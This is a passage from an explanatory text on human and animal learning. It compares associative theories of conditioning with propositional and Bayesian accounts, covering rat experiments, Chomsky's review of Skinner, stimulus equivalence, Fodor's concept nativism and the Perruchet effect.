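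The effect, called sensory preconditioning, depends on A and B being presented together, not on any resemblance between them. *The basolateral amygdala complex and perirhinal cortex represent focal and peripheral states* explains that, in a version with a sound, a light and a shock, rats do not become afraid of the sound if they hear it and see the light at separate times.

S–R theory has no good explanation for this. When the rats first heard A and B, there was no reward to strengthen a response, and A was absent later when food came. *How common is a common error term?* sets out two explanations, both of which require links between representations. At the test, A may call up the memory of B, which then calls up the memory of food. Or B may call up the memory of A during the training with food, so that A becomes linked to food directly. There is evidence for both, and which one happens may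 depend on the details of the training.

Hart, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) found, in *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex*, that a rat's response to a preconditioned cue, A, depends on whether the rat still wants the food. So A seems to bring to mind the food itself, not just a general feeling that something good is coming. A person might reason that A means B, B means food, and so A means food. The rats behave as if they had drawn this conclusion, but a chain of two associations, from A to B and from B to food, predicts the same behaviour.

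### Actions and habits

An experiment by Elliott, which Ormrod describes, gave an early sign that rats expect a particular food. Rats that had been running a maze for bran mash, a favourite, found sunflower seeds instead on the tenth day. They slowed down until they were slower than rats that had always got sunflower seeds. If food only strengthened the running, the rats that started with the better food should not have ended up slower.

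Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*, designed a cleaner test. Their rats pressed a lever to get one kind of pellet and received another kind regardless of what they did. The experimenters then taught each rat to dislike one of the two kinds by injecting it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after it had eaten that kind. Later the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer produced anything. Rats that had learned to dislike the lever's pellets pressed less than rats that had learned to dislike the free ones.

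The rats got no food during the test because otherwise they could have learned from the nasty pellets that pressing was no longer worthwhile. In S–R theory, the link from lever to pressing should have been as strong as before, since no press had ever had a bad result. The rats must have combined two things they learned at different times: that pressing gives this food, and that this food is now disgusting. Psychologists use the term goal-directed action for behaviour that depends on the current value of its result. People do much the same when they get ill from the fish at a restaurant and order something else on their next visit.

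Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing a lever pressed less when the food lost its value, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. After the longer training, pressing had apparently become a habit that the lever alone triggered. Hull thought all learned behaviour worked in much this way. Such habits would explain why people sometimes drive to their old office after changing jobs.

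However, overtraining does not always make rats insensitive to the value of the food. Colwill and Rescorla found in the 1980s that rats stayed sensitive to it even after long training when different responses earned different foods. Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) compared the arrangements directly and found that, after the same amount of training, rats with a choice of two levers and two foods remained goal-directed, while rats with only one lever and one food did not.

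The evidence in people is weaker still. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty reported in 2009 that volunteers with extra training kept pressing a button for a snack they had just eaten their fill of. But De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, described five experiments in which overtraining failed to produce habits, including an attempt to repeat that result. Bouton's review of habit and renewal, *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, offers a possible reason for the conflicting results. Habits seem to form when the reward is so predictable that the animal stops paying attention to what it is doing, and a surprise or a change of room can make the behaviour goal-directed again. If so, the number of repetitions is only a rough guide to whether a habit has formed. The evidence that habits exist is therefore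 stronger than the evidence that practice reliably creates them.

It is harder to settle whether goal-directed action requires more than associations. Heyes and Dickinson argued in 1990 that it requires both a belief that the action causes the outcome and a desire for that outcome. But two associations could be enough to stop the rat from pressing, if thinking of pressing evokes the thought of the pellets and that thought evokes nausea. To distinguish a causal belief from an association, an experiment must compare cases in which the same two events occur together but the causal relation between them differs.

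### Do rats reason about causes?

Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006) tried to create such a case in *Causal Reasoning in Rats*. Their rats learned that a light was followed sometimes by a tone and sometimes by food. Someone thinking about causes would conclude that the light produces both, so a tone suggests that the light has just been on and that food may be available.

A lever then appeared in the chamber for the first time. For some rats, pressing it sounded the tone, while others heard the tone regardless of what they did. A rat that has made the tone itself has no reason to suspect that the light was on, just as someone who pushes a barometer's needle to "storm" has no reason to expect rain. Rats that had produced the tone did look for food less than those that had merely heard it. When the sound was one that had led directly to food in training, rats looked for food equally whether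 or not they had caused it.

This is harder for associationism to explain than the maze experiments, because a link from tone to food should work the same way whatever produces the tone. But Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009) argued that pressing the lever may interfere with looking for food, since a rat can't press it with its nose in the food cup. The sound that led directly to food had a stronger link to it, and might have drawn the rats to the cup despite the pressing. Kutlu and Schmajuk (2012) also simulated the main results with an associative model in which surprising events change how much attention the animal pays. The experiment is a reason to take causal reasoning in rats seriously, but the case remains open because competition between pressing the lever and looking for food is a simple alternative explanation.

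### Skinner's account of language

Human speech was the hardest test for conditioning. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner treated talking as operant behaviour that other people reinforce. He sorted utterances by what makes a speaker produce them, and paid little attention to what they mean. A thirsty child who says "water" and gets a drink has produced what he called a mand, an utterance that depends on a need and specifies its reward. A child who says "water" on seeing a lake has produced a tact, which depends on the thing in view and which listeners reward with attention or approval. The same word can therefore have different causes, and a child might learn one use before the other.

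Other utterances depend on earlier words. A person may repeat what someone has just said, or answer "four" to "two plus two". Skinner also tried to explain how people produce some new sentences. A child who has learned "the boy's gun", "the boy's shoe" and "the boy's hat" may acquire a frame, "the boy's ___", and fill it with "bicycle" when a boy has one. Skinner had no experiments on ordinary conversation, and presented the book as an interpretation of speech using principles from the laboratory.

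### Chomsky's review

In 1959 the linguist Noam Chomsky attacked B. F. Skinner's book *Verbal Behavior* in a review that became more famous than the book. Chomsky argued that "stimulus" and "reinforcement" have fairly clear definitions in the laboratory, but that Skinner applied them so loosely to language that they explained nothing.

Skinner wrote that a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to subtle properties of the picture. Chomsky pointed out that the person could equally have said that it clashed with the wallpaper, was hanging too low, or reminded them of a camping trip. In each case a Skinnerian could name some property of the painting as the stimulus, but only after hearing the remark it was supposed to explain, so the stimulus can't be used to predict the remark. People also talk constantly about things that aren't there, which makes it even less clear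 what stimulus controls their words.

The term "reinforcement" had the same problem. Skinner allowed that people can reinforce themselves by hearing what they say, and that a writer can be reinforced by the thought of readers far in the future. Chomsky argued that "he was reinforced by it" then means little more than that he liked it or wanted it. He also denied that children learn language only because adults carefully reward good sentences.

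Chomsky's other main argument was that people continually produce and understand sentences they have never met before, which need not resemble old ones in any simple physical way. Frames don't explain this, because sentences can share a frame but differ in structure. For example, "marking papers can be a nuisance" and "struggling artists can be a nuisance" look alike, but a speaker who replaces "can be" has to use "is" in the first and "are" in the second. To choose the right verb, the speaker has to know that the first sentence is about an activity and the second is about people. A theory of links between words, or between words and things, needs a way to represent this difference. Large language models have reopened the question of whether a learner can learn this difference from examples alone.

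### MacCorquodale's reply

Skinner didn't answer the review, and the fullest behaviourist reply came only in 1970 from the psychologist Kenneth MacCorquodale. He complained that much of the review attacked Hull's theory and other ideas that Skinner did not hold, such as the claim that reinforcement works by reducing a need. He agreed that Skinner's account was an untested hypothesis, but said this was no argument against it, because the account extended principles that worked well elsewhere.

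MacCorquodale replied to the painting example by arguing that a remark usually has several causes at once. If someone has just asked which school the painter belonged to, "Dutch" becomes a likelier response than a remark about wallpaper. An experimenter could vary the question, the picture and the listener, and measure how each affects what people say. On this view, the difficulty of predicting a remark in a gallery doesn't refute behaviourism, just as the difficulty of predicting where a falling leaf will land doesn't refute physics.

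This is a reasonable defence of the idea that speech has causes in the speaker's surroundings and history, but a weaker one of Skinner's explanations of particular remarks, because in ordinary life nobody knows the speaker's history well enough to check them. MacCorquodale also said that a grammar describes the sentences people produce without explaining how they produce them. That may be so, but any explanation has to account for what the grammar describes, and in 1970 behaviourists had no detailed theory that did.

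### Stimulus equivalence

Behaviourists made more progress by studying how people go beyond what they have learned directly. In *Reading and Auditory-Visual Equivalences* (1971), Murray Sidman described a 17-year-old boy with a severe intellectual disability who could not read. The boy could already match spoken words to pictures and name the pictures. After Sidman taught him to match 20 spoken words to printed ones, he could match the printed words to the pictures and read many of the words aloud without further teaching.

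Sidman later set out a precise definition of what the boy had acquired. A set of items forms an equivalence class if a person, after learning only some of the matches, passes three further tests:

- **Reflexivity:** the person matches each item to itself.
- **Symmetry:** having learned to choose B when shown A, the person also chooses A when shown B.
- **Transitivity:** having learned to go from A to B and from B to C, the person also goes from A to C.

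The number of matches a person can make without being taught them grows quickly with the size of the class. Four items can be matched in 12 ways, counting A–B and B–A separately, so someone who learns A–B, B–C and C–D can work out the other 9. With ten items, learning 9 matches yields 81 more. This partly answers Chomsky's point about novelty, since most of the matches the person can make were never reinforced.

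S–R theory does not predict symmetry, because reward strengthened choosing B in response to A and never the reverse. Most animals also do poorly on tests of symmetry. Monkeys and baboons failed Sidman's tests, although a sea lion named Rio passed in the 1990s, and pigeons have shown symmetry after some special training procedures. A theory of links between representations explains symmetry better if the links run both ways. But equivalence is only one of many relations, and others do not hold in both directions. For example, if an elephant is bigger than a dog, the dog is smaller than the elephant.

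### Relational frame theory

Steven Hayes, Dermot Barnes-Holmes and Bryan Roche extended the approach to such relations in *Relational Frame Theory* (2001). In their theory, relating things is operant behaviour. A child hears that a cup is bigger than a spoon and a house is bigger than a car, and adults reward correct answers about which is bigger. After many examples, the child can use the word "bigger" to relate things whose appearance gives no clue. A child who learns that a small coin is worth more than a larger one can then prefer the small coin without having bought anything with either.

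The theory also predicts that the way fear or liking spreads between symbols depends on how the symbols are related. Dougher, Hamilton and colleagues (2007) tested this with three arbitrary symbols. They taught people to treat A as less than B, and B as less than C, and then paired B with a mild electric shock. In six of the eight participants, skin conductance, a sign of arousal, rose more for C than for B, although no shock had ever followed C. It rose less for A than for B.

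This result is difficult to explain with a theory in which representations merely activate each other. Fear that spread from B along such a link should be weaker at C, and the same links would give no reason for A and C to differ. The participants reacted as if C must mean a bigger shock. Relational frame theorists and De Houwer therefore agree that a learner needs to know how two things are related, as well as that they go together, but they disagree about what this knowledge is. Relational frame theorists think it is a skill of relating things, learned through reinforcement, while De Houwer thinks it is a proposition that the learner takes to be true.

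## How does a meaning-based theory explain learning, including conditioning?

Suppose a volunteer in a laboratory hears a tone several times and gets a mild shock after it each time. Soon the tone alone makes the volunteer's palms sweat. Where a conditioning theorist sees a link at work, Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2009 that the palms sweat because the volunteer believes a shock is coming. They saw no need for a separate mechanism that forms links automatically, though they gave unconscious processes of perception and memory a supporting role. In their theory, learning goes through four steps:

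1. The volunteer notices the tone and the shock.
2. The volunteer forms a proposition about how they are related, such as "the tone signals the shock".
3. The volunteer judges whether the proposition is true, using further trials and anything else they know.
4. When the tone sounds again, the volunteer remembers the proposition, concludes that a shock is on its way, and becomes tense.

The theory assumes that people who expect pain become tense, as many do in a dentist's waiting room, but it doesn't explain how a belief makes palms sweat.

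De Houwer compares forming the proposition to solving a problem. Many things in a person's surroundings vary together, and someone who responded to every such pattern would behave chaotically, so a learner has to find the patterns that matter. People can draw on their own experience, what others tell them, what they see happen to others, and what happens when they change something themselves. All these sources supply propositions, so a learner can combine information from them.

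A learner often needs information beyond the pairing itself to tell how two paired things are related. In *A Propositional Perspective on Context Effects in Human Associative Learning*, De Houwer gives the example of a doctor who finds a substance in a sick patient's blood. Removing the substance may cure the patient if it causes the disease, but will do little good if the disease produces it.

If Mitchell and colleagues are right, telling people about a relation should have much the same effect as letting them experience it. People should not learn from pairings they fail to notice, and what they learn should depend on their other beliefs.

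### Learning from instructions

In 1937 Cook and Harris told volunteers that a shock would follow a signal. The signal then produced a skin response, although no shock had ever followed it. Later experimenters first paired a signal with real shocks, then told people that no more shocks would come. The response to the signal dropped at once, whereas under the Rescorla–Wagner rule it would take a series of trials without shock to reduce it.

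Lovibond found in 2003 that people also combine what they experience with what they are told. His volunteers learned that a shock followed two cues together. They then learned, either from further trials or from the experimenter, that one of these cues was harmless by itself. This made them react more to the other cue, and how they had learned it made little difference.

These results are difficult for a theory in which only experience builds links, but an associationist can reply that words build them too. Damanskyy, Martiny-Huenger and Parks-Stamm (2023) found some support for this in *Associative Learning from Verbal Action-Effect Instructions*. Volunteers memorised a sentence such as "To make the screen blue, I will press the right key". A few minutes later they used the left and right keys to sort letters into vowels and consonants. The background turned blue on a quarter of the trials,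 and the experimenters had told them to ignore it. On those trials they tended to make more mistakes when the correct key was not the one in the sentence. They had never turned the screen blue by pressing a key, and the sentence was irrelevant to the letters, so the sentence seems to have affected them without their intending it.

Damanskyy and colleagues conclude that reading the sentence formed an association between the colour and the key. The effect was small. A comparison meant to rule out another explanation was inconclusive, because people who had learned about the key and the colour separately showed no significant effect but also did not differ significantly from the others. Still, the experiment makes instructed conditioning weaker evidence for reasoning than it first appears.

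Better evidence comes from instructions that reverse the effect of a pairing. De Houwer describes experiments by Peters and Gawronski, who showed people photographs of strangers together with words for character traits, having told them that the words were true of some strangers and that the others had the opposite traits. Among the strangers with the opposite traits, people liked those shown with words such as "friendly" less than those shown with unpleasant words. The same happened in quick tests meant to catch automatic reactions. A link between a stranger's face and the word "friendly" should instead have made people like the stranger more, whether the link came from seeing the two together or from an instruction.

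The result changed when people learned only afterwards which words to reverse. Their considered ratings still followed the instruction, but in one study's quick tests they liked the two kinds of reversed stranger about equally. De Houwer found much the same when he paired made-up words with real ones and then described them as opposites. He suggests that people assume by default that things shown together are alike, and that they can't erase this first proposition when they later learn otherwise. That may be true, but a leftover association would produce the same result, and the propositional theory didn't predict it in advance.

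People can also learn a relation that nobody has described to them. In an experiment by Shanks and Darby, volunteers read about patients' meals and predicted whether each patient would have an allergic reaction. Some foods caused a reaction when eaten alone but not together, and others caused one only when eaten together. The volunteers also learned that foods I and J each caused a reaction alone, but never saw what happened when a patient ate both.

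The Rescorla–Wagner rule adds the predictions for the two foods, so it predicts a strong reaction. But volunteers who had mastered the other meals predicted a reaction less often for I and J together than for two foods that had each been harmless alone. They seem to have learned the rule that combining foods reverses their effect, and applied it to foods that had never appeared together. Volunteers who had not mastered the other meals did not show this pattern, so people who see the same trials may learn in different ways.

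### Awareness and Brewer's review

The psychologist William Brewer sent his whole department at the University of Illinois a letter, *Dear Colleague (September 29, 1972)*, with a preprint of a review he published two years later as *There is no convincing evidence for operant or classical conditioning in adult humans*. He later called the letter "extraordinarily naive".

Brewer accepted that adults change their behaviour in conditioning experiments, but argued that they do so because they work out which event follows which, or what the experimenter wants. To test this explanation against automatic conditioning, he looked for studies in which the two predicted different results, such as those in which experimenters told people about the relation between events or hid it from them.

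In one group of studies on operant conditioning of speech, an experimenter murmured "mm-hmm" whenever a volunteer said a plural noun, and some volunteers began to say more plurals. The early studies reported that these volunteers did so without knowing why. Later researchers questioned people more carefully and found that the increase came mainly from those who had noticed what prompted the murmur, and that it began at about the time they noticed.

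Michael Dawson found something similar with shocks. His volunteers compared tones in what they thought was a study of hearing. Many were too busy comparing to notice that some of the tones signalled a shock. Only those who noticed sweated more at these tones than at the others. When Dawson and Biferno asked people on every trial what they expected, people sweated more at the signalling tones only once they expected the shock.

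The order of events in Dawson's experiments counts against the possibility that people sweat first and then notice the relation because they feel themselves getting tense. But learning and awareness may both depend on attention, so that a distracting task prevents both even though neither causes the other. Brewer's evidence therefore shows that conditioning in adults usually goes with awareness, but it is weaker support for the claim that beliefs produce the whole response. Spider phobias are an obvious difficulty for this claim, because people can remain afraid of spiders even when they know they are safe.

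### Blocking as an inference

Kamin's rats learned little about a light that came on with a noise they already feared. The Rescorla–Wagner rule explains this by the lack of a prediction error, but people may get the same result by reasoning. Suppose food A gives a patient a rash, and A and B together give the same rash. If B also caused rashes, the two foods together should have caused a worse one, so the patient can infer that B is harmless.

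The argument needs the premise that the effects of two causes add up. Lovibond and colleagues tested this in 2003 by first showing some people that two foods, each of which caused an allergic reaction, caused a stronger reaction when eaten together. These people later showed more blocking than the others. Mitchell and Lovibond had already found that blocking depended on this premise when they measured skin responses to signals for shock.

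The argument also fails if the effect is already as strong as it can be, because a second cause then has no room to add anything. As this predicts, people show more blocking when they know the outcome could have been stronger. They show less when they do a demanding second task while learning, which fits the idea that blocking takes effort. The Rescorla–Wagner rule doesn't include beliefs about whether effects add.

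Rats are sensitive to some of the same things. In a 2006 paper whose title began *Reasoning Rats*, Beckers and colleagues reported that rats showed less blocking if they had first learned, with other cues, that two signals together brought the same shock as either one alone. However, Haselgrove later produced the same pattern with an associative model in which different cues share some features, so that learning about the early cues carries over to the later ones. Such an explanation is less convincing for people, because of the effects of instructions and of the second task.

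People's beliefs about what a cue does can also affect what the cue blocks. In *Inhibitory Learning with Bidirectional Outcomes*, Chow, Lee and Lovibond (2023) showed volunteers that a patient's hormone level rose after food A but stayed the same after A and B together. This could mean that B prevents the hormone from rising, that B only stops A from working, or that B lowers the hormone enough to cancel out A's effect. Some people don't look for an explanation and just remember what each meal did.

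In a second experiment, B came with a new food and the hormone level fell. Someone who thinks B lowers the hormone can already explain the fall, and has no reason to think the new food caused it. B did block learning about the new food, most strongly among people who thought B lowered the hormone.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule can explain the average result. If a fall counts as an outcome below zero, B's negative strength predicts the fall and leaves no error to drive learning about the new food. It is harder for the rule to explain why people who saw the same trials differed in blocking according to the cause they had inferred. But Chow and colleagues did not assign people these beliefs, so people who learned more about B might have been more likely both to choose the explanation associated with blocking and to show blocking.

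### Words that mean the same

In 1939, Gregory Razran trained people to salivate at four printed words, *style*, *freeze*, *surf* and *urn*. He then tested them on words that sounded the same and words with similar meanings, such as *serf* and *wave* for *surf*. They salivated at both kinds, but more at the synonyms.

Riess (1940), in *Semantic Conditioning Involving the Galvanic Skin Reflex*, repeated the test with the same words, a loud buzzer and the skin response of students at Hunter College in New York. Each student saw a word with the buzzer until the word alone produced at least three times the original response on three out of four trials. The table gives the increase in the response to each word:

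| Trained word | Increase | Sound-alike | Increase | Synonym | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| style | 633% | stile | 33% | fashion | 33% |
| freeze | 220% | frieze | 140% | chill | 190% |
| surf | 255% | serf | 76% | wave | 147% |
| urn | 276% | earn | 129% | vase | 194% |

The average increase was 141% for synonyms and 94.5% for sound-alikes. Only four to nine students learned each word, and *style* showed no difference between the two. Riess reported no test of unrelated words after the training, so some of the increase may have come from students reacting more strongly to every word on the cards. This would not explain why synonyms gained more than sound-alikes in the other three sets.

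The response spread between words according to their meaning, which is hard to explain if the learner has connected the buzzer only to a printed shape or a sound. But this doesn't show that the students reasoned about the words. Jean Judson Smith concluded in a thesis that the spread may depend on how often people give one word as their first association to the other. *Surf* might make people think of *wave* simply because the words often occur together.

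Gilpin's *A Feature-Matching Model for Semantic Generalization, as Applied to the Phonetographic-Semantic Shift* offers another explanation without propositions. It proposes that people break each word down into features of sound or spelling and features of meaning, and respond to a new word according to how many features it shares with the trained one. The shift in the title is that a trained response spreads mainly to sound-alikes in young children but mainly to synonyms in older ones. The model can explain this if older children give more weight to meaning. Semantic conditioning is therefore good evidence that learners represent meanings, but they may represent them as features or links instead of propositions.

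### Learning a rule from three numbers

A theory that appeals to people's beliefs can explain almost any result if the theorist can choose the beliefs afterwards. De Houwer avoided a formal model that experiments could easily refute, because he thought such models oversimplify and their adjustable parameters protect them from refutation anyway. But the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which is a formal model, predicted that a cue could lose strength even when it was rewarded, and the propositional theory makes few predictions that exact.

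Other psychologists noticed the gap. Beckers and Vervliet (2009) thought the theory had advanced the study of learning in people and animals, but that associative models were still a valuable source of ideas. Mitchell, De Houwer and Lovibond replied to critics in *Link-based learning theory creates more problems than it solves*, where they accepted that parts of their theory needed more work. They asked for the same work from theorists who believe in a second, associative process, a view that *Associations and propositions* defends.

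Bayesian models of learning supply some of the missing detail by giving every hypothesis a probability and calculating how much each observation should change it. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum showed how this works with a game in which a computer uses a rule to choose numbers from 1 to 100. The player sees a few numbers that fit the rule and has to say which others do.

Suppose the player sees 10, 30 and 60. All three are even, but most people would guess that the rule is "multiples of ten". Bayes' theorem explains why:

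P(h | X) ∝ P(X | h) · P(h)

Here h is a hypothesis about the rule and X is the set of examples. The prior, P(h), is the probability of the hypothesis before the player has seen any examples. The likelihood, P(X | h), is the probability of these examples if the hypothesis is true. P(h | X) is the probability of the hypothesis after the player has seen the examples.

If the computer picks each example at random from the numbers that fit the rule, and can pick the same number twice, the likelihood is

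P(X | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

where |h| is how many numbers fit the rule and n is how many examples the player has seen. An example that doesn't fit reduces the likelihood to zero. Ten numbers up to 100 are multiples of ten, so the likelihood of three examples is (1/10)³, or 1 in 1,000. Fifty are even, so for "even numbers" it is (1/50)³, or 1 in 125,000. The examples therefore favour "multiples of ten" by 5³, or 125 to 1. It would be a strange coincidence for a computer that could have picked any even number to pick three multiples of ten.

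If these are the only two hypotheses and the player starts out considering them equally likely, the probability of "even numbers" falls from 50% to about 17% after one example and to 0.8% after three. The player should then be sure that 70 fits the rule, because it fits both hypotheses, but give 44 only a 0.8% chance. None of the examples rules out "even numbers", and the player doesn't need to be told that a guess was wrong.

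Tenenbaum found that people generalise in this way. After seeing only the number 60, they thought many numbers might fit. After 60, 80, 10 and 30, they accepted multiples of ten and little else, but after 60, 52, 57 and 55, they accepted numbers close to these. In the last case they behaved much as a theory of similarity predicts, so a single calculation can produce both rule-like and similarity-based learning.

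The calculation also depends on where the examples come from. If someone picks numbers without regard to the rule and the computer only says whether they fit, then 10, 30 and 60 are no more of a coincidence under "even numbers" than under "multiples of ten", and the ratio of 125 to 1 disappears. Xu and Tenenbaum found that children and adults gave a new word a narrower meaning when a teacher who knew the word chose the examples than when the learners chose most of them themselves. A link that grows stronger with each pairing would not depend on who chose the examples, unless the theorist adds something to it.

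The same reasoning can produce blocking. Suppose that each food has a 30% chance of being a cause of rashes, independently of the others, and that a food which causes rashes always does so. The patient gets a rash after eating C and D together, and the player knows nothing about either food. At least one of them must cause rashes, so the probability that D does rises from 30% to 0.3/0.51, or about 59%. If the player already knows that A causes rashes, a rash after A and B gives no information about B, and the probability that B causes rashes stays at 30%. B therefore seems less likely than D to cause rashes, even if the effects of foods don't add up. If they do add up, and the rash was no worse than with A alone, the probability for B falls to zero. This matches the finding that a belief in adding effects strengthens blocking.

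### Fodor's problem

The number game is easy partly because the player already has the idea of a multiple of ten. Bayes' theorem can raise or lower the probability of a hypothesis, but a probability that starts at zero stays there, and a hypothesis the player can't express has no probability to update. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this was a problem for every theory in which people learn concepts by testing hypotheses. In 2008 he wrote, "The very idea of concept learning is, I think, confused."

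Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, trace Fodor's argument that most concepts with their own word are innate. In 1975 he argued that learning can't expand what a mind can express. To learn a new basic concept by testing hypotheses, the learner would have to form a hypothesis that already contains it. In 1981 he added that attempts to define concepts with their own word almost always fail, and concluded that very few of them are built out of simpler concepts. If the rest are basic, and basic concepts can't be learned, then people must be born with CARBURETOR, or at least with a disposition to acquire it that experience merely sets off.

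By 2008 Fodor had extended the argument to concepts that clearly have parts. To learn the concept GREEN OR TRIANGULAR, someone has to test the hypothesis that certain things are green or triangular. But anyone who can think of things as green or triangular already has the concept, and can learn only which things it applies to or what other people call it. Fodor called this fixing a belief, and denied that it was learning a concept.

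The argument also applies to minds that don't use anything like sentences. Rule and Piantadosi point out that a neural network's design fixes in advance which sets of weights are possible, so training only selects from among them.

A common reply is that not all learning is hypothesis testing. People also learn through habituation, memorisation and association, and might acquire concepts in some of these ways. Mitchell and colleagues cannot easily accept this reply, because they want to explain association itself as reasoning about propositions. In a more detailed reply, the psychologist Susan Carey argued that children first learn "one, two, three" as a list of words with little meaning. They then extend an analogy between the list and small groups of objects until they have number concepts they could not represent before. Georges Rey answered that children must have been able to represent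 those numbers all along, and had only made that ability usable.

Rule and Piantadosi instead accept that learning can't increase what a mind is able to express in principle. They argue that human minds can already carry out any computation a computer can, given enough time and memory. Some very simple systems can do this too, such as a row of black and white squares with eight rules for changing their colours. If concepts are computations, a mind with similarly simple parts could build any concept, including CARBURETOR, without being born with any ready-made concepts.

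This also answers the argument from failed definitions. A concept may have parts that are too simple to be concepts themselves, just as a text file is made of bits rather than smaller text files. That would explain why nobody can define the concept in words.

Real minds have limited memory, but learning can extend what they are able to express in practice. Suppose someone can hold only five symbols in mind at once, and a concept requires six. If the person learns to treat first one group of three symbols and then the other as single units, the concept takes up only two places, and the person can now think it.

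Finally, Rule and Piantadosi treat having a concept as a matter of degree:

degree of possession = T(c) − R(c)

T(c) is the total information, in bits, needed to specify the concept c, and R(c) is how much of it the learner still has to get from outside. The paper illustrates this with the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits. A plain word processor can produce the book only if someone types it all in. A program with an unlabelled button for each of the 19 chapters already contains nearly all of the book and needs only the right order, which takes log₂(19!), or about 57 bits.

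By this measure, a player of the number game acquires a concept. If "multiples of ten" starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, it takes about ten bits to pick it out from the alternatives. If the examples raise its probability to one half, it takes one bit. Fodor would say that only a belief has changed, but for Rule and Piantadosi this change in belief also means that the player possesses the concept more fully.

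The reply works well against the claim that people are born with CARBURETOR as a finished concept. It works less well against the 2008 argument, which doesn't depend on whether concepts have parts, as Rule and Piantadosi acknowledge. There they rely mainly on their new measure, which a follower of Fodor can reject, though there is a good reason to accept it. If being able to build a concept is enough for having it, then a newborn has the concept of a carburettor just as a mechanic does, and the word "have" no longer marks a difference that psychologists want to explain.

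The reply does not fully explain where good hypotheses come from. A mind that can express anything can also express "10, 30 and 60 only", which fits the examples better than "multiples of ten". Only three numbers satisfy it, so its likelihood is (10/3)³, or about 37, times as high. The player prefers "multiples of ten" only because its prior is much higher. Rule and Piantadosi suggest that much of a child's development consists of making useful concepts easier to reach, and years of counting in tens could well do this for "multiples of ten". But that learning also needs priors, so the child must favour some hypotheses before any learning starts.

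## Is some human learning untouched by what the learner believes?

If people learn from pairings only by forming beliefs about them, a learned response should not grow stronger while the expectation behind it grows weaker. Most experiments can't test this, because each new pairing should strengthen both a link between the paired events and an expectation. In *A Pitfall for the Expectancy Theory of Human Eyelid Conditioning* (1985), the French psychologist Pierre Perruchet reported a way to make the two change in opposite directions.

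### The Perruchet effect

Sixteen students heard a tone 156 times. On a random half of the trials, a puff of nitrogen hit the left eye about a second after the tone began. The students knew the odds were even. Before each trial they rated how strongly they expected a puff, and Perruchet recorded whether they blinked in the half-second before the puff was due.

A random sequence contains runs of the same kind of trial, which Perruchet limited to four. After several puffs in a row, people tend to expect no puff on the next trial, an error called the gambler's fallacy. If expectation causes the blinks, people should blink less after a run of puffs. The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts the opposite. Suppose the tone's strength is 0.5 and each trial removes 30% of the error. Three pairings in a row then raise the strength to about 0.83, and three tones without a puff lower it to about 0.17.

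The students' expectations followed the gambler's fallacy, except that after a single trial they tended to expect the same outcome again. Their blinks instead followed the Rescorla–Wagner rule, so they blinked most when they least expected a puff. In a second experiment, without ratings, the estimated rate of blinking rose by about 20 percentage points from the longest runs without puffs to the longest runs with them.

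Other researchers found the same pattern when a picture signalled a shock on half the trials. People sweated more at the picture after a run of shocks, although they expected a shock less. The pattern even appears in voluntary movements. In *Dissociating the Effects of Automatic Activation and Explicit Expectancy on Reaction Times* (Perruchet, Cleeremans and Destrebecqz, 2006), 20 students pressed a key whenever a white square followed a tone. On the whole, they pressed faster as their expectation of the square fell.

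According to *Associations and propositions*, a 2014 review by Ian McLaren and colleagues, Mitchell, De Houwer and Lovibond have conceded that this is some of the best evidence for a second learning process. Perruchet was more cautious in 1985. He suggested that people might hold the exact interval between tone and puff in short-term memory, where it fades unless a new pairing refreshes it. People would then be gaining and losing a kind of knowledge, though not a belief about whether a puff is coming.

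### Learning or priming?

During a run of pairings, people also get several puffs in a row, which could make them blink more without their having learned anything more about the tone. Recent puffs might make people readier to blink at anything (sensitisation), or one blink might make the next one easier (response priming).

Perruchet tried to rule this out with a group of 14 people who got the same tones and puffs, but never together. Their blinking did not rise significantly after runs of puffs. But these people had little reason to blink at the tone, so there may have been no response for the puffs to prime. In *Is Perruchet's dissociation ... evidence for two learning systems?*, Weidemann, Tangen and colleagues (2009) instead mixed some puffs without a tone into the usual sequence. Runs of these puffs did not increase blinking at the tone. The team, which included Lovibond and Mitchell,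 found this hard to reconcile with a single process in which expectation produces the blinks. However, there were few such runs, so the experiment could have missed a modest priming effect.

Later experiments found stronger signs of priming. In 2010 Mitchell and others repeated the key-pressing task, but the tone no longer predicted when the square would appear. People were slower overall, but they still sped up after a run of squares by about as much as before. Weidemann and Lovibond (2016), in *The role of US recency in the Perruchet effect in eyeblink conditioning*, gave people a puff on every trial and varied only its timing relative to the signal. The link between signal and puff should still have strengthened and weakened while the puffs stayed equally recent, yet the usual trend in blinking disappeared.

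Signals that predict perfectly can also separate the explanations. If one signal always comes before a puff and another never does, their links should soon settle and recent trials should matter much less, but priming should continue as before. Weidemann, McAndrew and colleagues tested this with blinks in the three experiments of *Evidence for multiple processes contributing to the Perruchet effect*. People who could easily tell the signals apart still blinked more after recent puffs, and the trend was not reliably weaker than in people who could hardly tell them apart. But when Lee Cheong Lem, Moul and colleagues used perfect predictors in a test of response speed in *Associations or Repetitions?* (2018), the trend vanished, as a theory of links predicts.

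The length of a run also helps to distinguish links from priming, because a link should keep growing with each pairing, whereas a single puff may be enough for most of the priming. In two of the three blink experiments, blinking depended on whether the last trial had included a puff, but the number of such trials in a row made no clear difference. In the first experiment, both mattered. Both also matter in pooled data from ten groups who went through Perruchet's original kind of procedure, so Weidemann and colleagues think that priming and links each contribute.

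Destrebecqz, Vande Velde and colleagues (2019), in *Saving the Perruchet effect*, reached a similar conclusion with 101 people who pressed a key to show which way an arrow pointed. People got faster as the arrow kept pointing the same way, even when tones came at random times. They sped up slightly more when a tone came half a second before every arrow, but this reliable warning may just have helped them use a movement they had already primed.

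On present evidence, the response in Perruchet's procedure does go against what participants expect, and priming produces a good part of it. A learned link probably contributes too, but the experiments disagree about how much. The division matters because priming is a temporary change in readiness, so it would not show that people have a second way of learning which events go together.

### Fears and dislikes that outlast the facts

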